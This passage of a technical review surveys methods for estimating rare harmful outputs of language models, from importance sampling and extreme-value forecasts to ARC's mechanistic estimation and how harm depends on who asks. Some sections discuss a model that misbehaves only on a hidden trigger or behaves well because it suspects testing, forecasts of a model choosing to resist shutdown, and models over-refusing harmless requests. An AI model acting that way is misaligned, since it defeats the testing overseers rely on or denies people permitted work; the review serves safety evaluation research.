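The 30-fold saving applies to sorting requests into two groups on one small model. It doesn't show how accurate the estimated probabilities are. AUC would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high, and a request with a risk of one in 50,000 belongs to the same group as one with a risk of one in 500. The method may well overestimate risk, because the fit leaves out any mixture that gives no harmful answers in 100. A mixture with a true rate of 0.5% is therefore either left out or entered at 1% or more.

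Logit Path Extrapolation also did better than importance sampling in this test. A fair comparison would tune both methods, but here the importance sampling drew directly from the less safe variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important.

The main uncertainty is whether the line stays straight. Pernice and Aranguri observed the trend on one pair of models and say that it may not hold in other settings. There is no theoretical reason for it to hold all the way to the original model. If safety training had almost eliminated one kind of harmful answer but left another at a low, steady rate, the curve would fall steeply and then flatten, and a line fitted to the steep part would underestimate the risk.

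If the trend holds more widely, the method could be useful because it works for any test with a pass-or-fail result. A developer could apply it to a whole conversation, or to an automated search for harmful answers, without calculating the weight of every possible outcome.

### Sampling from the original model alone

Two other methods do not need a less safe variant of the model. One is the weighted ensemble method in Liu and colleagues' paper, which starts many answers at once and gives each an equal weight. At intervals, it groups the unfinished answers, first by similarity in the model's activations and later by their harm scores. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, so that all groups continue with about the same number of answers. Copies share the weight of their group, so ten copies of an answer with a weight of 0.001 get 0.0001 each. The final estimate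 is the total weight of the harmful answers, and it is unbiased no matter how the method forms the groups.

The average estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26% on the three kinds of harm in the Llama test. These errors were smaller than those from the rerun of importance sampling, but no better than expected from plain sampling. The method was also tested on a much rarer event, a tiny model writing a toxic story, which has a probability near one in 80,000. There, the best versions needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

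The weighted ensemble's samples remain useful if the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and re-estimated the probability from the same samples. At the lowest threshold, the ensemble's estimates were within 14% of the reference, while importance sampling gave less than half the true value. The model variant used for importance sampling had learned to produce stories that were toxic by the old definition, so it seldom produced milder ones. Plain samples are just as reusable, so a developer who expects to revise the judge's criteria has a reason to keep them.

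Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a Markov chain, a sequence in which each answer is a modified version of the one before. The method cuts the current answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new answer by a rule that favours higher scores on whatever the researchers want to study. In the long run, the chain visits each answer in proportion to

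p(x) · e^(b · score(x))

where b sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. Running chains with several values of b and then dividing out the known factor e^(b · score) gives the probability of each score under the original model.

They tried this on an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Using as many generated tokens as 4.2 million plain samples, the chains could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could, with much narrower relative confidence intervals at those probabilities. Some estimates for the rarest outputs still changed by nearly their own size when the chains ran twice as long, so these are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

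Dorman and colleagues did not study harm. Their method would be harder to apply to it because the chain needs a score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to the target, and a judge scores most refusals 0. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the chains found no examples of single-token events rarer than about one in 100,000.

The search also revealed a weakness in the readability score. Many of the stories that scored as hardest to read were nonsense that repeated one syllable dozens of times. A search for the answers that a harm judge scores highest could likewise turn up harmless answers that the judge scored wrongly.

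### The judge limits what sampling can measure

All these methods estimate how often a judge would label an answer harmful. If θ is the true rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = s · θ + f · (1 − θ)

Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The measured rate is about 11 in 10,000, and 92% of the flagged answers are harmless. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation. When the true rate and the false-flag rate are both 0.1%, about half of flagged items are false alarms.

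Drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate, and importance sampling reaches that wrong rate with fewer samples. In the toy example, a refusal has a weight of 2 and a harmful answer from Variant 1 has a weight of 0.002, so one wrongly flagged refusal counts as much as 1,000 of those harmful answers.

If s and f are known, solving the equation for θ removes the error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

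θ = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For rare harm, however, the evaluator has to know f very precisely. To estimate a true rate of one in 10,000 to within about 10% when f is one in 1,000, people would have to label roughly ten million harmless answers. Having people check only the flagged answers takes much less work. This judge would flag about 1,100 answers in a million, all of which a small team could read.

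Angell and colleagues' judge must have been more accurate than this on plain refusals. If it had wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, nearly every request to every model would have had at least one flagged answer among its 10,000. But 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B had none, so the judge probably wrongly flagged fewer than about 2 in 100,000 of that model's answers.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B are less certain. A false-flag rate of 1.3 in 10,000 would produce the 74% figure even if no answer were harmful. The real rate may be much lower, but partial answers are harder to judge than refusals. In one example from the paper, Llama warns that making fake passports is illegal, then gives general information about how people do it. The judge gave this answer 0.75, the lowest grade that counts as harmful.

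A judge's false alarms matter more when one flagged answer is enough to count a request as a failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* criticises this practice in tests of jailbreaks. In one comparison, the attack that seemed most successful had the lowest success rate after a correction for false alarms. Pernice and Aranguri's sorting test is even more sensitive to false alarms, because a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 100,000 would put 63% of perfectly safe requests in the risky group.

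Judges also miss harmful answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, found that a judge caught only about a fifth of failure patterns, and it warns that a measured rate near zero is weak evidence of the true rate. If a judge catches a known share s of harmful answers, n answers with no flags show only that the risk is below about 3/(s · n). When s is one fifth, this limit is five times as high as 3/n. If the judge never recognises some kind of harm, such as a wrong dose of medicine, no number of samples will reveal it.

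## The riskiest requests in a large deployment

Two deployments can have the same expected number of harmful answers and still need different remedies. In the earlier example, the first deployment has a million requests, each with a query risk of one in a million. The second has two requests with a query risk of 50% and 999,998 with no risk. Both have one expected harmful answer. A developer could remove the danger in the second deployment by finding and fixing the two risky requests. In the first, every request is equally risky, so only a safer model or a filter on its answers would help.

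### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast three quantities that separate such cases. If p₁ to pₙ are the query risks of the n requests a model will receive, the quantities are:

- Worst-query risk, the largest of p₁, …, pₙ.
- Behaviour frequency, the share of requests whose query risk is above a chosen level τ.
- Aggregate risk, introduced earlier as the chance of at least one harmful answer, or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

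The table compares three deployments of a million requests.

| Query risks | Expected harmful answers | Aggregate risk | Worst-query risk | Requests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All one in a million | 1 | 63% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 100 at 1%, the rest at 0 | 1 | 63% | 1% | 0 |
| 2 at 50%, the rest at 0 | 1 | 75% | 50% | 2 |

Aggregate risk is nearly the same for all three, but worst-query risk differs by a factor of 500,000. That difference matters because people can send the same request again. A request with a 50% risk takes two attempts on average to produce a harmful answer, while one with a one-in-a-million risk takes a million. Behaviour frequency helps with planning because, if τ is the refusal threshold, it is the share of traffic that the system would decline.

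Counting tested requests above τ works only if some exceed it, so forecasting the riskiest requests in a large deployment requires a different method.

### Extending the trend

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random draws. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records. By its central theorem, the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, follows one of three families of distribution for a wide range of starting distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family and treat the upper tail as thinning exponentially, so each fixed rise in a score threshold divides the number of requests above the threshold by the same factor.

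Query risk itself can't behave like this, because it stops at 1. The researchers therefore convert each risk p into a score with no upper limit, using natural logarithms:

z = −log(−log p)

A risk of 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, a risk of 0.5 has 0.37, and a risk of 0.99 has 4.60. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure the query risk of m test requests and convert each one to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, record the share S of test requests that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the next, and so on.
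3. Fit a straight line, log S = a·z + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the size of the deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

If z(n) is the score that one request in n reaches, the last step gives

−log n = a·z(n) + b

z(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints log n − b where the last line has log n + b, which is a sign error. Converting back to a probability p(n) gives

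−log p(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, −log p(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a query risk of 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 has a risk of 0.01. In base-10 logarithms, −log p(n) falls from 4 to 2, so it halves with every tenfold increase in n.

| Requests | −log₁₀ of the worst risk | Worst risk | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.0001 | measured |
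| 1,000 | 2 | 0.01 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.32 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.56 | forecast |

The line through the two measured points has a ≈ −3.32 and b ≈ −11.98. With the sign as printed, the formula gives 99% for the worst of 100 requests, but the measured value is 0.01%.

The forecast is sensitive to its starting points. If the worst of 1,000 requests had a risk of 0.003 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 requests would fall from 0.32 to 0.10. The forecast is also a typical value for the worst request, not an upper limit. On average, one request in n reaches p(n), so the chance that at least one of n requests reaches it is about 63%.

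The same line also gives the other two measures. Behaviour frequency is 1/n, where n is the value at which p(n) equals τ. In the example, one request in 10,000 has a risk above 10%. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate the deployment by drawing n requests at random. They give the riskiest 1/m of requests a risk read off the line, give the rest a query risk measured in the test, and put all the values into the product formula.

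### How close the forecasts came

To check forecasts at scale, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. Measuring each request's query risk by sampling and judging thousands of answers would have taken too much compute, so most of the experiments used proxies for harm. One was the probability that the model would produce a particular sentence of harmful information. Another was the probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given the words before it. The researchers could calculate both from token probabilities without sampling any answers.

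They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test requests instead of a line to the top ten. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of operator instructions. The table shows the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong, converted from their average errors on a logarithmic scale.

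| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 50 | 240 |
| Behaviour frequency, informative word | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 20 | 330 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned option | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned option | 11 | 12,500 |

The baseline does worst on behaviour frequency because a modest error in the risk of the top requests leads to a much larger error in how many requests exceed a given risk level. It also underestimated the worst-query risk of harmful sentences 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method, and underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

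The extreme-value method's typical error was 50-fold, but its errors varied widely. Its forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The method did better with larger test sets. With 100 test requests and a deployment of 10,000, it was no better than the baseline, and both were typically wrong by a factor of more than 100. With 900 test requests and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten.

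The proxies are imperfect measures of harm. A model can give the same information in many wordings, so the probability of one exact sentence may be far below the query risk. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per request and counting those that contained the informative word anywhere. This is closer to query risk, though a wrong or evasive answer could contain the word too. The forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for reusing the highest risk in the test set. The method predicted the rise in 75% of cases where the worst risk was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the deployment, though this figure doesn't count false warnings.

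The forecasts can also guide the search for dangerous requests. In one experiment, a tester with a fixed budget could use a cheap model to write many requests or a better model to write fewer. In 63% of cases, choosing by forecast led to the option that would find the riskier request, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

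### When the line misleads

The straight line is an assumption, with less theoretical support than the method implies. Jones and colleagues motivate it by suggesting that trying more requests is like adding optimisation steps in training, where a model's error falls along a predictable curve as computation increases. But membership of the Gumbel family doesn't guarantee a straight tail. The largest of many draws from a bell curve also tends towards a Gumbel distribution, yet the bell curve's tail thins faster and faster. A line fitted to part of that tail and extended would overestimate the risk, and the error would grow the further the line was extended. Jones and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiment with the two request-writing models, where forecasts tended to be slightly too high, especially the longer ones.

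Sampling noise has a similar effect. If 1,000 requests all have a query risk of exactly 1% and a developer samples 100 answers to each, the ten highest counts will mostly be four or five harmful answers, with an occasional six. The method would extrapolate from these counts as if they reflected real differences in risk, and forecast a worst risk above 5% for a larger deployment, when the true worst risk is still 1%. Estimating the risk of the top requests again with fresh samples would remove most of this error. Jones and colleagues suggest saving computation by stopping early on requests that are unlikely to be among the ten highest, and using importance sampling for the rest.

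A rare type of request can cause the opposite error. Suppose one request in 50,000 uses a technique that gets a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of including no such requests. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from other requests, and their trend contains no information about the technique. But a deployment of 100,000 requests has an 86% chance of including at least one request that uses it.

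This can happen even when the test requests come from the same source as the deployment requests, as the method requires. The experiments met this requirement because the researchers split one large pool of requests at random. In real deployments, attackers change their wording when an attempt fails, and users find new purposes for a model after its release. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test requests from past traffic or a small public trial, and running the forecast continuously during deployment so that it reflects changes in how people use the model.

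Jones and colleagues' longest forecasts covered deployments about a thousand times larger than the test set. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They expect this to work, but checking it would require measuring the query risk of a billion requests.

### Failures that no sample will show

Extending a trend works only if the test requests show one. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on research at the Alignment Research Center, describes a model that behaves well unless its input convinces it that the year is 2032. Testers could try to convince it by changing the dates on news articles, but a capable model might notice other details that didn't fit. Every test request would then have a query risk of almost 0, and the forecast would be almost 0 too.

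The center is a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) sets out the general problem. Let D be a source of random inputs x, M a model, and C a detector that equals 1 when an output is catastrophic. The task is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

when the probability is so small that no affordable number of samples will contain an example. If x includes the random numbers used to choose tokens, this is the average query risk over D, with C as the judge.

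Knowledge of a model's structure can help estimate the frequency of an event that nobody has seen. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold at once. Each has a probability of one in a million, so the joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing the catastrophe happen would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities.

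The estimate is only right if the three conditions are independent. If the same feature of the input triggers all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An evaluator therefore has to know why the conditions occur, as well as how often.

A rough figure may be enough for the center's purpose. If a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, it will sometimes misjudge whether it is, so its probability of catastrophe should be well above that of a model without this tendency. Detecting the gap would identify the dangerous model even if both estimates were inaccurate. The estimate wouldn't predict how many harmful answers the model will give next month, though, because D has to be much broader than real traffic for the trigger to have any chance of appearing.

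### Four methods on small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* tested four methods on a simplified version of this problem. The models were transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with only one, two or four layers. Their inputs were short strings of tokens drawn independently from eight sources, such as English words or fragments of computer code. The "catastrophe" was one arbitrary token getting the highest logit, the score a model gives each possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities.

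The experiment used up to 256 target tokens for each input source and model, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Running each model on 4.3 billion inputs gave the true values. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 inputs, so plain sampling would usually miss the target token.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target and then correct for the search by importance sampling:

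- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling estimates how much each possible input token raises the target's logit, and draws the helpful tokens more often. It chooses the token at each position separately, so it misses effects that depend on a combination.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling changes one token of an input at a time and tends to keep changes that raise the target's logit. Because it scores the whole input, it can find combinations.

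The other two use activation extrapolation. They fit a simple statistical description to activations or logits from ordinary inputs, then calculate how often that description would produce the target:

- Gaussian Logit Difference measures the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, treats the gap as following a bell curve, and estimates how often it would close.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, one along a single chosen direction and one containing everything else. It then pairs each first part with every second part. From 65,536 inputs this makes about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and a sorting trick counts those that produce the target without listing them all.

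Pairing helps most when both parts contribute about equally to the target. Detecting an event of probability p then takes roughly 1/√p inputs, or about 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If only one part matters, pairing gives no advantage over plain sampling.

The researchers scored each estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average scores, and lower is better. The first row shows the score from using the best single guess for all tokens, which is about what plain sampling can achieve here.

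| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods beat both extrapolation methods on average at every size. In the four-layer model, the method that searches for combinations was clearly the best, probably because larger models respond more to how tokens interact. Quadratic Logit Decomposition got worse with depth. Giving it many more inputs helped only up to a point, and it still did worse than the search methods. The remaining error must come largely from treating the two parts of its decomposition as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

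These scores overstate how well every method would work in practice. Many raw estimates were exactly 0, which would have an infinite penalty, so the researchers first adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer worried about a one-in-a-billion catastrophe has no known probabilities to fit such a formula to. The ranking also covers only fairly simple search methods. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that more advanced sampling techniques might have done better, but the researchers didn't implement them because they were more interested in extrapolation.

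### The case for methods that need no example

The researchers prefer the approach that performed worse because a search can't estimate the probability of something it never finds. Their clearest example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to calculate from an input but practically impossible to reverse. No feasible search will find an input that produces a particular 256-bit hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Every search method would fail in the same way on a model that misbehaved only after a particular hash.

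Estimating the probability of a catastrophe could also help in training, because developers could adjust the model to lower the estimate. If the estimate comes from a search method, this amounts to finding examples where the model fails and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Training with an estimate that needed no examples could reduce failures that adversarial training never encounters.

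Hilton acknowledges that search methods currently work better in practice. The hope is that, with an estimator, testers will no longer have to construct a convincing document from 2032. They could randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, until at least a few of the possible documents would be convincing. The estimator would then have to detect from the network's structure that certain internal signals would trigger the bad behaviour if they all occurred together.

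An audience member asked why a probability measured on one distribution should be informative about a more adversarial one. Hilton answered that adversarial training has the same problem, because testers must be able to imagine plausible situations. The Alignment Research Center also concedes that its methods could miss a model that would cause harm only on one specific input that the testers didn't know about. It proposes building into D any information the model has about its future inputs, but how to do this is an unsolved problem.

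Simple forms of extrapolation can also fail badly on an ordinary network. One natural approach describes the distribution of activations at each layer and uses it to estimate the distribution at the next layer. Suppose a network calculates a complicated yes-or-no property of its input, calculates it again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the probability of outputting 1 is 100%. A layer-by-layer description that can't represent the calculation treats the results as two independent coin flips and gives 50%.

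### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the center changed its goal to estimating any property of a network at least as accurately as sampling does, for the same amount of computation. It calls the conjecture that this is always possible the matching sampling principle. In the version in *Competing with sampling*, an estimator receives a network's parameters and an explanation of their structure, which can be about as long as the parameters themselves. In the time it takes to run the network on N inputs, it must estimate the average output with a mean squared error of at most

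(variance of the output) / N

which is the error of plain sampling. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it reasons from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

That last condition is strict. Suppose that everything known about a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on all of 100 random test inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would use 1 for those 100 inputs but keep its estimate at 0 for all the others until someone explained the pattern. This seems unreasonable for an ordinary program, but it makes more sense for a model that may behave well in tests because they are tests, since good results are then weak evidence about other inputs.

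The center's first version of the principle had a loophole, because the "explanation" could simply state the answer. The current version requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. A further version adds that finding the explanation should take no more computation than about the amount used to train the network. Without this requirement, a good explanation might exist but take too much computation to find. This could happen with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that inspection may not reveal. The principle remains a conjecture, and the center has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

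### Results on random networks

The best evidence for the principle so far comes from untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a table of weights and applying a fixed function to each number. The weights were random. The task was to estimate the average output of one particular network over random inputs without running it on any.

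Their method follows a summary of the activations through the network. The summary consists of cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the averages and covariances, followed by terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The inputs have a known distribution, so their cumulants are known exactly. At each layer the method calculates the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights, dropping terms that are small in wide networks. For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that the best version reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. (The proof covers networks whose fixed functions are polynomials, while most of the experiments used a more common function.)

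The method was also tested on rare events by estimating how often a number inside a network of width 256 would exceed a high threshold. Using as much computation as 5,695 plain samples, it had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000. Plain sampling with the same budget would have a typical relative error of about 1,000% at that probability, which is worse than always answering 0. The method remained more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities of about one in 50 million.

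The advantage shrinks in deeper networks. In networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current software often takes longer to run than sampling. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees stop applying once the weights are no longer random.

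The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The harder step is updating the estimate as training changes the weights, since training can make the dropped terms important. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other random problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has, but these problems also lack the structure that training creates.

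In June 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, described the center's work on learned structure as half-baked and said that the center did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. The methods also assume that inputs follow a known formula, which people's requests to a chatbot do not. Analyzing a model's weights cannot show how often people ask for homework help, so the author proposes learning the distribution of requests from samples and using mechanistic analysis only for the model.

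## Harm that depends on who asks and why

The methods described so far estimate how often a judge would label an answer harmful. Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on who reads the answer, what they want it for and what they would have done without it. Most of these facts never appear in the request, so even a perfect estimate of query risk would leave the probability of real-world harm unknown.

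### Why a text has no single probability of harm

The argument has five steps:

1. Different people can send exactly the same text.
2. They differ in what they would do with an answer and in what it would do to them.
3. The system can't see these differences, except where the text reveals them.
4. Its forecast of injury therefore has to be an average over the people who might have sent the text, weighted by how common each kind of person is.
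5. The text doesn't determine which people to include in that average.

If all five hold, a text has a probability of harm only relative to some population of askers.

The first step is clearly true of a question like "which common medicines are dangerous together?" but less clearly true of a long conversation that only one person will ever have. For such a conversation, the forecast has to be based on people who would write something similar, and someone has to decide what counts as similar.

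The fifth step is the easiest to dispute. A critic could say that the right population is everyone who sends this text to this system, which would give a single number. But that number depends on the product's users as much as on the text, so it changes if the developer puts the same model in a different product or if the product starts to attract different users.

Query risk doesn't have this problem, because a nurse and a person in despair who send identical requests face the same distribution of answers.

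### A product of three factors

This means that we can split the probability of harm into three parts, of which query risk is the only one that sampling can measure:

P(harm | request) = (share of askers at risk) × (query risk) × (chance that the answer makes the difference)

The askers at risk are those who would do harm or be harmed, on purpose or by accident. An answer makes the difference if an injury would not have happened without it.

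Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0.5% of the people who ask the medicines question are at risk. A judge that flags any answer specific enough to act on gives the question a query risk of 0.4. In 5% of cases where a person at risk gets such an answer, it leads to harm that would not otherwise have happened. The probability of harm is 0.005 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Suppose that earlier messages in the conversation suggest despair, and that 30% of people who write such messages before this question are at risk. If nothing else changes, the estimated probability of harm is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.006, or 6 in 1,000, which is 60 times the earlier estimate for the same question.

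To raise the share of askers at risk from 0.5% to 30%, the earlier messages would have to be about 85 times as common among those at risk as among the rest. This is the same arithmetic as the base-rate correction. Few remarks are that informative, but a direct statement of intent could be.

In practice, query risk would probably change as well, because the model also reads the earlier messages. If they made the model careful enough to lower query risk to 0.05, the probability of harm would be 7.5 in 10,000. A developer who measured query risk on the question alone and applied it to the whole conversation would miss this change.

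Sampling can measure a query risk of 0.4 to within a few percentage points. But if the share at risk is between 0.1% and 2%, and the chance of making the difference is between 1% and 20%, the probability of harm is between 4 and 1,600 in a million. Measuring query risk more precisely would barely narrow this 400-fold range.

The product leaves out injuries from answers that the judge passes, such as answers that give a wrong dose. It also leaves out the injuries that a good answer prevents, which for a question like this one could easily outnumber those it causes.

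### Which population a request belongs to

The operator's instructions often show what kind of product the user is using. The next table applies the same query risk and 5% chance of making the difference to four invented populations.

| Who is asking | Share at risk | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff using a pharmacy's reference tool | 0.01% | 2 in a million |
| Users of a general assistant | 0.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
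| Users of a crisis-support service | 10% | 2 in 1,000 |
| Users of a general assistant whose earlier messages suggest despair | 30% | 6 in 1,000 |

The true figure for pharmacy staff would be even lower, since they already know which medicines interact and the answer would seldom make a difference to them.

A narrower population usually fits the person asking better, but there is less data about it. By the rule used earlier for sampling answers, estimating a share of 0.5% to within about 10% takes 100 cases, or about 20,000 askers whose later lives the researcher knows about. Developers almost never have such data even for all their users together. For people who wrote one particular sequence of messages, they may have one case or none. They have to choose between a population they can measure and one that resembles the user, and this choice can change the forecast more than any improvement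 in the model's safety.

### What people claim about themselves

People often state who they are or why they ask, and the system usually can't check. How much the claim should change the forecast depends on how often harmless and at-risk askers make it. Suppose 0.5% of all askers are at risk. If 10% of harmless askers say truthfully that they are nurses, and 1% of at-risk askers say so falsely, then about 0.05% of the people who make the claim are at risk.

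If the system gives self-described nurses fuller answers, askers at risk may learn to say they are nurses. Once half of them do, 2.5% of claimants are at risk, five times the share among all askers. The claim, which used to be reassuring, is now a mild warning sign because the forecast relied on it. An operator can avoid most of this problem by checking professional credentials at login, which makes false claims much harder.

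Models sometimes treat an innocent purpose as suspicious. In a small experiment, *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* tested four models from Anthropic and Google on rewriting harmful requests as safe ones. Some of the models refused more often when told the work was for AI safety research, even though the task was harmless either way. The extra refusals would make sense only if people who mention safety research were more dangerous than people who don't, and the experiment gives no reason to think so.

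### Whether the answer makes the difference

To estimate this factor, researchers need to compare what people achieve with and without the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does this for one hypothetical route to large-scale harm. Experts estimate how many attempts people will make in a year and how much damage a successful attempt would do. Researchers then use tests of the model's capabilities to help estimate how much an assistant adds, and calculate the difference in expected damage with and without it. This figure covers a whole deployment, and a developer can't divide it among single requests without further assumptions.

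Experiments with people are more direct, but they are usually small. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either a new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The researchers graded each plan on 14 weighted indicators. Because the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, they say they can conclude only that neither model gives novices material help. Even that seems too strong, since such a sample is a poor basis for ruling out an effect. The choice of comparison also matters, because a new model may add little to what an existing one provides even when both add a good deal to what a novice could find alone.

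Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, estimate the difference from the answer itself. Their system extracts up to ten technical claims from it, searches for each in public sources, and rates how hard the claim is to find and how hard it would be to combine with the others. This gives a rating from 1 to 4 for "net-new risk". A second rating from 1 to 4 measures whether someone could carry out the instructions. The total score is

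severity × (0 if the model refused, otherwise 1) × (executability + net-new risk) / 8

Three doctoral researchers rated answers to 173 questions. They agreed well on executability (0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement) and on net-new risk (0.77), but less well when they gave one overall score for harm (0.57). This is a good reason to estimate the parts separately. Adding the two ratings is harder to justify, because an answer with no new information for the reader can still get five-eighths of the maximum score, whereas it would contribute no risk in the product above.

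### Severity and difficulty

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose another product:

expected harm = severity × P(the user carries it out | the model's answer)

One paper assumes that the probability of harm falls as the "execution cost" rises, meaning the expertise, equipment, time and money a person would need. It doesn't measure the probability directly. On its scale, writing a threatening message scores 1, and projects that need world-class expertise and extensive resources score 5. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled both execution cost and severity.

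Chen and colleagues' main finding is that models refuse requests more often when the harm is hard to carry out, which the study measures as a higher cost. Among requests with a severity of 3, one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models complied with 6.9% at cost 1, 1.1% at cost 2 and none at cost 5. Chen and colleagues think models should do the opposite, because at equal severity the easier harm is more likely to happen. They also labelled unsafe requests from two large collections of real chats, where the average costs were 1.35 and 1.13. The averages for four standard safety benchmarks were about one and a half times as high, so these benchmarks test models on harms that are harder to carry out than those in most real unsafe requests.

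Harms that are easy to carry out often need no help from a model. Suppose 80% of people who want to send a threatening message succeed with a model's help and 78% succeed without it. The model's answer adds two percentage points. If a difficult project succeeds 3% of the time with help and 0.1% without, the answer adds 2.9 points, and the resulting harm is probably far worse. A model that refuses the difficult project more firmly may therefore be right. To show otherwise, Chen and colleagues would need to estimate how much the answer changes the outcome, as Li and colleagues try to do.

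The labels are also weak evidence. Gpt-oss-120b matched human labels for cost exactly in 68% of 115 cases and came within one level in 96%. One level is a large error here, since the benchmarks' average costs were only 1.5 to 2.1. The paper reports no human check of the severity labels, and three features of the labelling instructions make the results harder to interpret:

- The model labelled cost from the request alone, although the formula is about what a user could do with the answer.
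- The instructions for severity asked about the expertise needed and whether the harm was feasible, so severity already includes part of the cost.
- They also said to label an ambiguous request by its most harmful plausible interpretation, which ignores how few of the people asking may mean it that way.

Some requests have contradictory labels. They are labelled cost 0, which means they harm no one, but also severity 3, "severe harm". The model complied with 34.4% of these requests, the highest rate at that severity.

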